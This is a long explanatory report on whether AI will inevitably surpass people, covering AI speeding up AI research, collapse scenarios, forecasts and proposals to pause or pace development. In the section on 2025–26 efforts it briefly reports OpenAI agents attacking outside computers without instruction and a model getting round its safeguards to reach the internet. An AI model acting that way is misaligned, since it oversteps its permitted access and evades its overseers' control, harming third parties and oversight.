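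Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Naam estimates that the models' time horizon for research is about 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, and found that July's results were much like those for the first seven months of the year as a whole. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview had a horizon of three hours at the same success rate, 12 times as long, though Naam admits that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. In Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

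These figures are good evidence that AI can't yet do AI research alone. They are weaker evidence that it isn't speeding up that research, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by looking at research spending. They argue, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it costs more than the last. They concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, had also argued that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff, although he expected a year or more of rapid progress.

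### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders had little evidence until 5 November, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR's staff saw internal test scores, data on computing and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

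METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people. It saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it was not confident.

Employees gave much higher figures. Those using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people answered quick polls with little thought, and making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

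A note from METR (2026) in July had tried to connect the two kinds of speed. Anthropic's code output had grown eightfold. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and can partly make up for slow work of one kind by doing more of the other, a standard economic formula puts their total output at the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times what it was. If the other half of the job were a strict bottleneck, total output could only double. This was one researcher's view, that of Thomas Kwa, and others at METR disagreed. The estimate also assumes that the extra code was as good as the old.

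The public can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but found it hard to say by how much. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

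There is another explanation for the doubling. nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous writer has kept adding to, that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. AI's help could not have caused that speedup, because coding agents weren't good enough yet. The likely cause was the training of reasoning models, and Anthropic may have had the same jump a year later. If so, Anthropic's progress should settle at the new rate, whereas it should keep accelerating if AI's help is the cause. One year of data is too little to tell. Todd reached the same conclusion in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from the evidence available then.

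### A jump in OpenAI's base models

A language model is first *pretrained* to predict the next token of existing text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote with Tom Cunningham for METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

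gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation than AI speeding up the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and an OpenAI executive described a model of March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Ordinary human work would then have produced the jump, and the steep fall should end when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of data.

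Measured by loss, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, yet the capabilities index rose faster during those years. As with processor speeds, engineers found another route to improvement when one stalled. OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training, which loss does not cover. Kaplan (2026) stresses the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also reports Anthropic's own falling loss.

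### Whether AI research is like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to become good at AI research as suddenly as it became good at mathematics. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that AI systems have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever computers can check the answers and give them thousands of rounds of practice. He thinks AI research is similar because much of it consists of persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed without having to stop, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

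Patel is right that a computer can check some research results, such as whether a new method trains a model more cheaply. Otherwise his argument has the same weakness as Wang's, because a computer can't as easily check whether a question was worth asking. His figure of 50 also leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments, and more researchers would have to share the same chips.

Adding more AI researchers may not solve the hard problems either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looked at experiments in which many AI agents work in parallel. The agents got through many problems faster, but their gains on harder problems shrank quickly and sometimes seemed to stop. He accepts that there are few such experiments and that better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

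Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks the dispute depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. He doubts that the answer matters as much as people assume. In about three years, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers to solving a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He expects machines to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years if progress continues at its present steady rate.

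## Whether a collapse of civilisation could stop it

Behind Harris's first door, computers never improve again, which would require a disaster that destroys civilisation as we know it. Even that might not be enough. A war or plague that set technology back 200 years would delay machines by roughly 200 years, but the argument that they will overtake us doesn't depend on when it happens.

| Outcome | What happens | Whether machines could still overtake people |
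|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone dies | No |
| Permanent collapse | People survive but never rebuild an advanced society | No |
| Collapse with recovery | People rebuild after decades or centuries | Yes, much later |
| Loss of chipmaking | Society carries on, but without new advanced chips for some years | Yes, somewhat later |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a collapse of civilisation as a large and persistent loss of the organisation, technology and institutions that sustain today's global society. It separates how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it, so a collapse could last for centuries without being permanent.

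### What past collapses destroyed

Bostrom points out that every collapse in history has been local, and that other advanced societies survived. In *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp (2025) uses a database of more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years, which lasted 326 years on average. Empires of over a million square kilometres averaged only 155. Most of the states ended without a wider collapse, so these figures don't measure how long civilisations last.

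Kemp contrasts Rome with Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but people never abandoned it, and the eastern half of its empire lasted roughly another thousand years. Cahokia lost half its population in fifty years and was empty little more than a century later, and nobody revived it. Cities returned to the region only because people elsewhere had gone on building them.

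The archaeologist Joseph Tainter's general explanation for collapses, as Bostrom summarises it, is that societies secure food and energy by becoming more complex, with more officials, roads, soldiers and colonies. Each addition brings a smaller return, and a society that can't scale back eventually collapses because it can no longer sustain its complexity. Chipmaking looks a little like this, since each doubling of chip density takes more researchers than the last. But the industry is still very profitable, so it doesn't seem close to the point where Tainter would expect trouble.

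Some collapses also destroyed skills. The Mycenaean Greeks kept palace records in a script called Linear B, which disappeared around 1200 BCE, and Greeks did not write again for about 400 years. Potters in Britain gave up the wheel after Roman rule ended in the early fifth century and took it up again about 300 years later. Builders in western Europe largely lost the Roman method of making concrete that sets under water. The English engineer John Smeaton worked out how to make a good underwater mortar in the 1750s, some 1,300 years after the western empire fell.

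Roman concrete was standing all over Europe during those centuries, and a Roman architect's written account of it survived, but neither was enough. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, quotes the remark that aqueducts are "worthless without a society around them" to maintain them.

All these gaps ended, but often with help from neighbours. The Greeks adapted their new alphabet from the Phoenicians, and British potters could learn from the Continent. After a global collapse there might be nobody to learn from.

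The main limit of the historical evidence is that no global industrial society has ever collapsed. The record is also very incomplete. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), a review of Kemp's book, notes that 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from it.

Kemp thinks the past is still relevant, because people's psychology hasn't changed and the modern world depends even more on cities, states and a few kinds of grain. According to Penguin's summary of *Goliath’s Curse* (2025), a future collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible". It is easy to believe that the collapse of such a tightly connected world would be global and swift, but history gives much less support to the idea that it would be irreversible, since cities and states eventually returned to nearly every region that lost them.

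### Whether collapse could repeat forever

One collapse followed by recovery would only delay machines that surpass human intelligence, but an endless series of collapses might keep people from ever building them. Bostrom argues that such a series would need an improbably well-tuned cause, one that brought down every advanced civilisation, including those that knew what had happened to earlier ones, without ever killing everyone. A problem that each civilisation had a realistic chance of solving would not be enough, because one of them would eventually solve it. If each new civilisation had a 10 per cent chance of escaping the cycle, the chance that 50 in a row failed to escape would be about 0.5 per cent.

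Even if every civilisation eventually collapsed, one could still build machines that surpass people before it fell. Ours has gone from the first electronic computers to today's AI in about 80 years, so to prevent this, every successor would have to collapse at roughly our level of technology or below.

But the chance of escape may fall with each attempt, because each civilisation uses up some of the easiest coal, oil and ore. If the chance started at 10 per cent and halved each time, the chance that at least one civilisation escaped would never exceed about 19 per cent, however many tried. The machines stayed below 90 for the same reason, because their yearly gains halved. So Bostrom's argument works only if collapses don't keep making recovery harder.

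### Starting again without easy coal and oil

Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thinks survivors would have to develop differently from how we did. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people have already taken the easily accessible oil. The first industrial revolution ran on cheap coal near the surface, and much of that has gone too.

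One reply is that plenty of coal remains. The world has about a trillion tonnes worth mining today, more than a century's supply at the current rate, and miners dig some of it from open pits. This reply gets weaker the longer industry keeps burning coal.

Wood is another possible fuel. The blog Afflictor, discussing an essay by Dartnell, calls charcoal and wood gas interesting substitutes. Brazil still smelts some of its iron with charcoal, and during the Second World War hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on wood gas, which is made by heating wood with too little air for it to burn completely. But forests grow slowly, so wood might support a smaller industry than coal did.

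Survivors would also have advantages that people in 1750 lacked. They would know that electricity, vaccines and computers were possible, and could take refined metal from ruined buildings. Solar power now costs less than coal power, but making solar panels requires an industry that survivors would first have to rebuild. Hydroelectric power would be easier to restore, since a simple generator needs little more than a turbine, magnets and copper wire.

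People can prepare for a collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models cycles of collapse and recovery, treats the share of a civilisation's capacity that survives and the delay before it recovers as things people can improve. It mentions collections of essential knowledge and the Arctic seed vault on Svalbard, which holds more than a million seed samples. Ladish (2020) expects full recovery within a few decades to a couple of hundred years, but thinks action by states would help much more than archives. The history of Roman concrete gives that view some support.

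Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never recover from. Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on the question, also calls unrecoverable collapse unlikely in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*. They are probably right, though they are judging something nobody has seen. A shortage of fossil fuels seems more likely to slow a recovery than to prevent it.

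### How bad and how likely

Nuclear war is the most closely modelled of these disasters. In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would starve if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. A war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere would leave about 255 million people without food by the end of the second year. With 47 million tonnes, 2.5 billion people would be without food. In a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, the bombs would kill 360 million people directly, and 150 million tonnes of soot would cut crop production by about 90 per cent and leave 5.3 billion without food.

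These estimates assume that international trade in food stops, and scientists disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. But even in the worst case, about a billion of the model's 6.7 billion people survive. That is roughly the world's population in the early nineteenth century, when the Industrial Revolution was spreading. A pandemic that killed 95 per cent of people today would leave about 400 million, twice as many as Bostrom says were alive in the year 1.

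Models like these don't estimate how likely a war or pandemic is, so those estimates can only come from judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including experts on the risks and *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports the median forecasts. Experts gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 9 and 1 per cent.

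There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually worried about such risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The participants' short-run accuracy doesn't show who is right either. After 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about long-run risk.

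Toby Ord gave a higher estimate in his book *The Precipice* (2020), about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. By existential catastrophe he means anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* says he warned readers that his numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. He put the risk from AI alone at one in ten, more than half of the total. An AI that ended humanity's prospects would very likely have surpassed people first, so that part of the risk is hardly a reason to think machines won't overtake us. Ord put the risk from nuclear war at only one in a thousand.

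### Whether a catastrophe would come first

To be compared with a date for AI, a forecast for 2100 must be converted into a yearly risk. Assuming the risk is the same every year from 2023 to 2100, and the superforecasters' 9 per cent is right, the chance of no catastrophe in all 78 years is 0.91. The chance of no catastrophe in a single year is the 78th root of that, about 0.99879, so the yearly risk is about 0.12 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is then 1 − 0.99879ⁿ.

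The table applies this to machines that pass people either 5 or 50 years from now.

| Forecast for 2100 | Risk each year | Risk before AI passes people, in 5 years | Risk before AI passes people, in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (9%) | 0.12% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Catastrophe, experts (20%) | 0.29% | 1.4% | 13% |
| Extinction, superforecasters (1%) | 0.013% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
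| Extinction, experts (6%) | 0.08% | 0.4% | 3.9% |

It is reasonable to assume a steady risk. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that the superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 0.85 per cent by 2030, 3.85 per cent by 2050 and 9.05 per cent by 2100. Those figures imply an annual risk of 0.11, 0.15 and 0.11 per cent in the three successive periods.

If AI arrives soon, even the more pessimistic group's estimates imply little risk that a catastrophe will happen first. That risk is about ten times as high if AI takes fifty years to arrive.

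A catastrophe does not always lead to collapse, however. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in about five years, yet Europeans were printing books a century later. Suppose, for illustration, that one catastrophe in five leads to a collapse and one collapse in five is permanent. On the superforecasters' figures, permanent collapse would then add about 0.2 percentage points to the 0.6 per cent chance of extinction over 50 years, making the combined risk less than 1 per cent. On the experts' figures, the combined risk would be between 4 and 5 per cent.

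### A few chip factories

Chipmaking could fail without a wider collapse. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. One company, TSMC, makes most of those chips, largely in Taiwan. A war over Taiwan could therefore cut off most of the supply at once, which would be a much bigger shock than the routine shortages that limit AI companies now.

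It would still only be a delay. Samsung and Intel make advanced chips elsewhere, and TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about four years from the start of construction to mass production. Replacing ASML would take longer, because its machines contain parts from thousands of suppliers. Meanwhile, existing chips would keep running, and researchers could use them to keep improving their methods. A ten-year delay would also leave ten more years for a larger disaster, adding about 1.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe at the superforecasters' rate.

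In a global collapse, chipmaking might be one of the last skills to return. The Linear B script vanished because only a few palace scribes could write it. Most adults can now read and write, so writing should survive almost anything. But very few people know how to make an advanced chip, and each of them knows only part of the process.

### If AI causes the disaster

AI could itself cause a collapse that keeps it from overtaking people. It wouldn't have to be more intelligent than us in general. A system specialised in viruses could help someone make a deadly one, and a faulty warning system could start a nuclear war. Hadshar reports that superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 0.01 per cent by 2030 and 2.13 per cent by 2100, while AI experts put it at 0.35 and 12 per cent for the same dates.

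Much of that risk seems to come from machines that would already have matched people at most work, or would be doing so at the time. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent when they assumed that by 2070 AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the economy as profoundly.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people could have the means to recover from a collapse and still permanently lose control of their future. If they lost control to more capable machines, the collapse would not have stopped AI from surpassing human intelligence. A smaller disaster might do more to prevent that, by persuading the survivors never to build such machines again.

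## Whether people could choose to stop

Scientists, voters and governments have held back several technologies that others wanted to develop, which counts against Harris's claim that AI has "no brake to pull". The argument that machines will overtake people has no deadline, so only a permanent ban on AI development would defeat it. A pause or a slower pace would only postpone this, unless people used the extra time to agree on a ban.

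### What a permanent ban would need

Bostrom identified three conditions for humanity to "decide" to stop developing technology beyond a certain level. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue, despite the momentum of research. Their decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement. It would also have to last for tens of thousands of years or more.

He was writing about all the technologies that could transform human life. A ban on advanced AI alone would require people to give up much less, but if his completion conjecture is right, each generation would find the ban easier to break.

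Bostrom adds that whatever makes the ban work must not itself transform human life, as mind control or total surveillance might. This condition is harder to meet for AI, because governments might want very capable machines to detect people building very capable machines. But he accepts that a stable political system with great powers of surveillance could keep things as they are for a long time.

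Permanence is the hardest condition to meet. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly risk halved every century as people got used to the ban, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting forever.

### Technologies that people held back

| Technology | What stopped | For how long |
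|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some gene-splicing experiments | About seven months, in 1974–75 |
| Biological weapons | Lawful development by members of a treaty | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet breach |
| Human reproductive cloning | Attempts to produce a cloned baby, as far as anyone has confirmed | Since it became a realistic prospect in 1996 |
| Nuclear power | All reactors in Italy and in Germany | Since 1990 and 2023 |
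| Supersonic airliners | Passenger flights | Since 2003 |

The pause on recombinant DNA research worked as its organisers intended. In July 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because a new bacterium might escape and spread disease. Their colleagues seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, which regulators later relaxed as the fears faded. By 1982 companies were selling insulin made by altered bacteria. The pause made the technology safer and may have delayed it slightly, but nobody meant it to prevent it altogether.

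The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. An international treaty followed that was meant to ban these weapons permanently, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the treaty, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992.

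Human cloning comes closest to meeting Bostrom's conditions. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 succeeded once in 277 attempts, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys. Dozens of countries forbid cloning a baby. The United States has no federal law against it, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning isn't binding, yet nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. But the risk to the child is high and few people want a clone, so there has been little pressure on the bans.

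Decisions to stop using a technology can be local or commercial, as nuclear power and supersonic flight show. Italians voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident, and Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, while France kept its reactors and China built dozens. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it. The United States also banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise, though in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

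Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, collected many more examples in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She pointed out that American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. She also listed geoengineering and human genetic modification. A Chinese scientist did edit babies' genes in 2018, but a court sent him to prison and no known wave of imitators followed.

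Grace's examples show that people don't always build whatever is useful. They are weaker evidence that people could give up AI permanently, because most of these restraints were partial or have ended. Grace also wondered whether countries had given up some weapons because they weren't very useful.

### Why AI is a harder case

AI offers more to whoever goes ahead with it than any of the technologies in the table did. Cloning had almost no market, and Concorde's was never large. Nuclear power was valuable, but a country could burn coal or gas instead. Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial share sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Investors who have paid that much expect the company to keep improving its product.

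The resources AI needs make a ban easier to enforce, at least for now. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could find a site like that, whereas someone can grow anthrax in an ordinary building. The chips also come from very few factories.

This advantage may not last. If algorithms kept becoming three times more efficient each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $17,000 in ten years. A ban on large training runs alone would therefore have to cover smaller runs each year. Stopping research on algorithms as well would slow the fall in cost, but that research is much easier to hide than a data centre. Inspectors would also have to worry about copies, because a finished model is a file that someone can steal.

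### What people tried in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it.

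Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, it weakened the pledge so that it would no longer have to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

By the summer, people in the industry were talking about "pacing". An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" but giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to check.

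Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compared studying the dangers of advanced AI in that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models behave badly in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks even one or two extra years would now greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said they supported the plan, but Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's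 AI.

Some work did stop. By their own accounts, in August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several. In September an OpenAI model got round its safeguards and gained access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

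Governments did much less. Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. At the United Nations several leaders called for restraint. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls but said the situation required practical solutions.

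The United States and China also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes what the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected from the next round of talks in November: the two governments would share methods for testing models before release and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. These steps are useful, but none limits what either country may build. Bessent added that the two countries would go on competing.

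The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause other advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a department to oversee the technology. In November Sanders urged the new Democratic majority to pass such measures.

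### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for laws that would include "speed limits" on AI self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

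Outsiders have little way to check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, from a sceptical newsletter, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The company's share prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and its products kept coming out on schedule. The article still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. UA.News reports that smaller experiments continued during the delay, though Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work.

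Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 per cent, and a 90-day wait by at most 75 per cent. The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

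OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew and people became more capable.

| Measure | Kind | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Ban on superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
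| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI | The ban if Congress repeals it, the pause when safety rules exist |
| OpenAI's September pause | Pause | When OpenAI decides |
| Anthropic's delay | Pause in one kind of training | January 2027 or later, when Anthropic decides |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Slower pace | 14 days after training each frontier model |
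| OpenAI's proposed limit | Cap above the human level | Rises over time |

None of these measures would permanently keep machines from surpassing people. Altman's limit is based on the assumption that machines will surpass people. A ban on superintelligence would still allow a machine that matched the average person, or was somewhat better than the best person, if it fell short of the law's definition of superintelligence.

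### Whether one side can stop alone

Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and its benefits are great. Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails because China is determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

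Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much time safety work requires. Amodei hopes for a year or two, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-year pause could therefore eliminate that lead, and a pause of many years would need China's agreement. Lifland is right that a domestic slowdown can't provide the time he wants, but that doesn't show that China would agree to a pause.

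Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks enforceable rules could provide this confidence even without trust.

A simple example shows when she would be right. Suppose each country values the outcome at 3 if both stop, 1 if both race, and 0 if it stops while its rival races. Racing while the rival stops is worth only 2, because a lone winner might lose control of its machine. If a country thinks its rival will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. It should therefore stop if p is above one half. Inspections that raised p from 40 to 60 per cent would change its decision from racing to stopping.

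If winning alone is instead worth 4, racing is worth 3p + 1. This is always more than 3p, the value of stopping, so the country should race even if it is certain that its rival will stop. An agreement would then need penalties as well as inspections.

Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins fits the second case. OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, which fits the first case if it thinks racing would mean losing control. Grace has made a similar point, that racing makes little sense for anyone who expects it to kill the winner. So a good part of the disagreement about whether countries can stop comes from disagreement about how dangerous the machines are.

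### Whether believing it makes it happen

Noah Smith argues, much as Vinge did, that an intelligence explosion will happen if it is possible. Other writers see such claims as political. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of inevitable superintelligence serves the people who build AI. He says it makes their choices look like forces of nature and draws attention away from other ways of developing and governing the technology.

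Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who benefits from it. But O'Sullivan is right that calling the outcome "inevitable" obscures the decisions behind it, since particular companies choose to train each model and particular governments let them.

Alexandr Wang's criticism of "lazy thinking" is more surprising, because he runs Meta's AI work. According to Raj, Wang wants the whole industry to leave its "default path". The statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang never says Meta will slow down or stop, or that governments should make it. Fithian's alternative, quoted in Common Dreams, is to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. Meta is still trying to build superintelligence, although Wang may sincerely doubt that it is inevitable.

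Anthropic has given this belief as a reason for its own work. Lawfare quotes the company as saying that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have companies focused on safety at the front. If several companies reason this way, each builds AI because it expects the others to, and their actions confirm those expectations. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic races in order to set a good example, it induces others to race too.

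In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In the same essay, he describes the arrival of powerful AI as an inevitable rite of passage, but he doesn't ask whether that belief might be self-fulfilling too.

The payoff numbers suggest that expecting a race can help cause one if winning alone is worth 2. A country that is sure its rival will race then has to race too, although both would prefer to stop. If winning alone is worth 4, both countries race whatever they believe. Anthropic's reasoning may also be sound for Anthropic, because a single company that stopped would change little if the others carried on.

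Mistaken beliefs about a rival have kept races going before. Ken Alibek, once second-in-command of the main Soviet biological weapons organisation, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had given up their own biological weapons. The Americans had, but the treaty banning these weapons gave neither side a way to prove it. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb.

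## What experts and forecasters expect

In surveys, AI researchers usually estimate when machines will surpass people and are seldom asked whether this will happen. The share who answer "never" is better evidence about whether the outcome is inevitable than the dates, which get most of the attention.

### The dates researchers give

Four times since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question concerns feasibility rather than adoption, and excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers from the 2023 round and found a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the next round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the date was 2042, according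 to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

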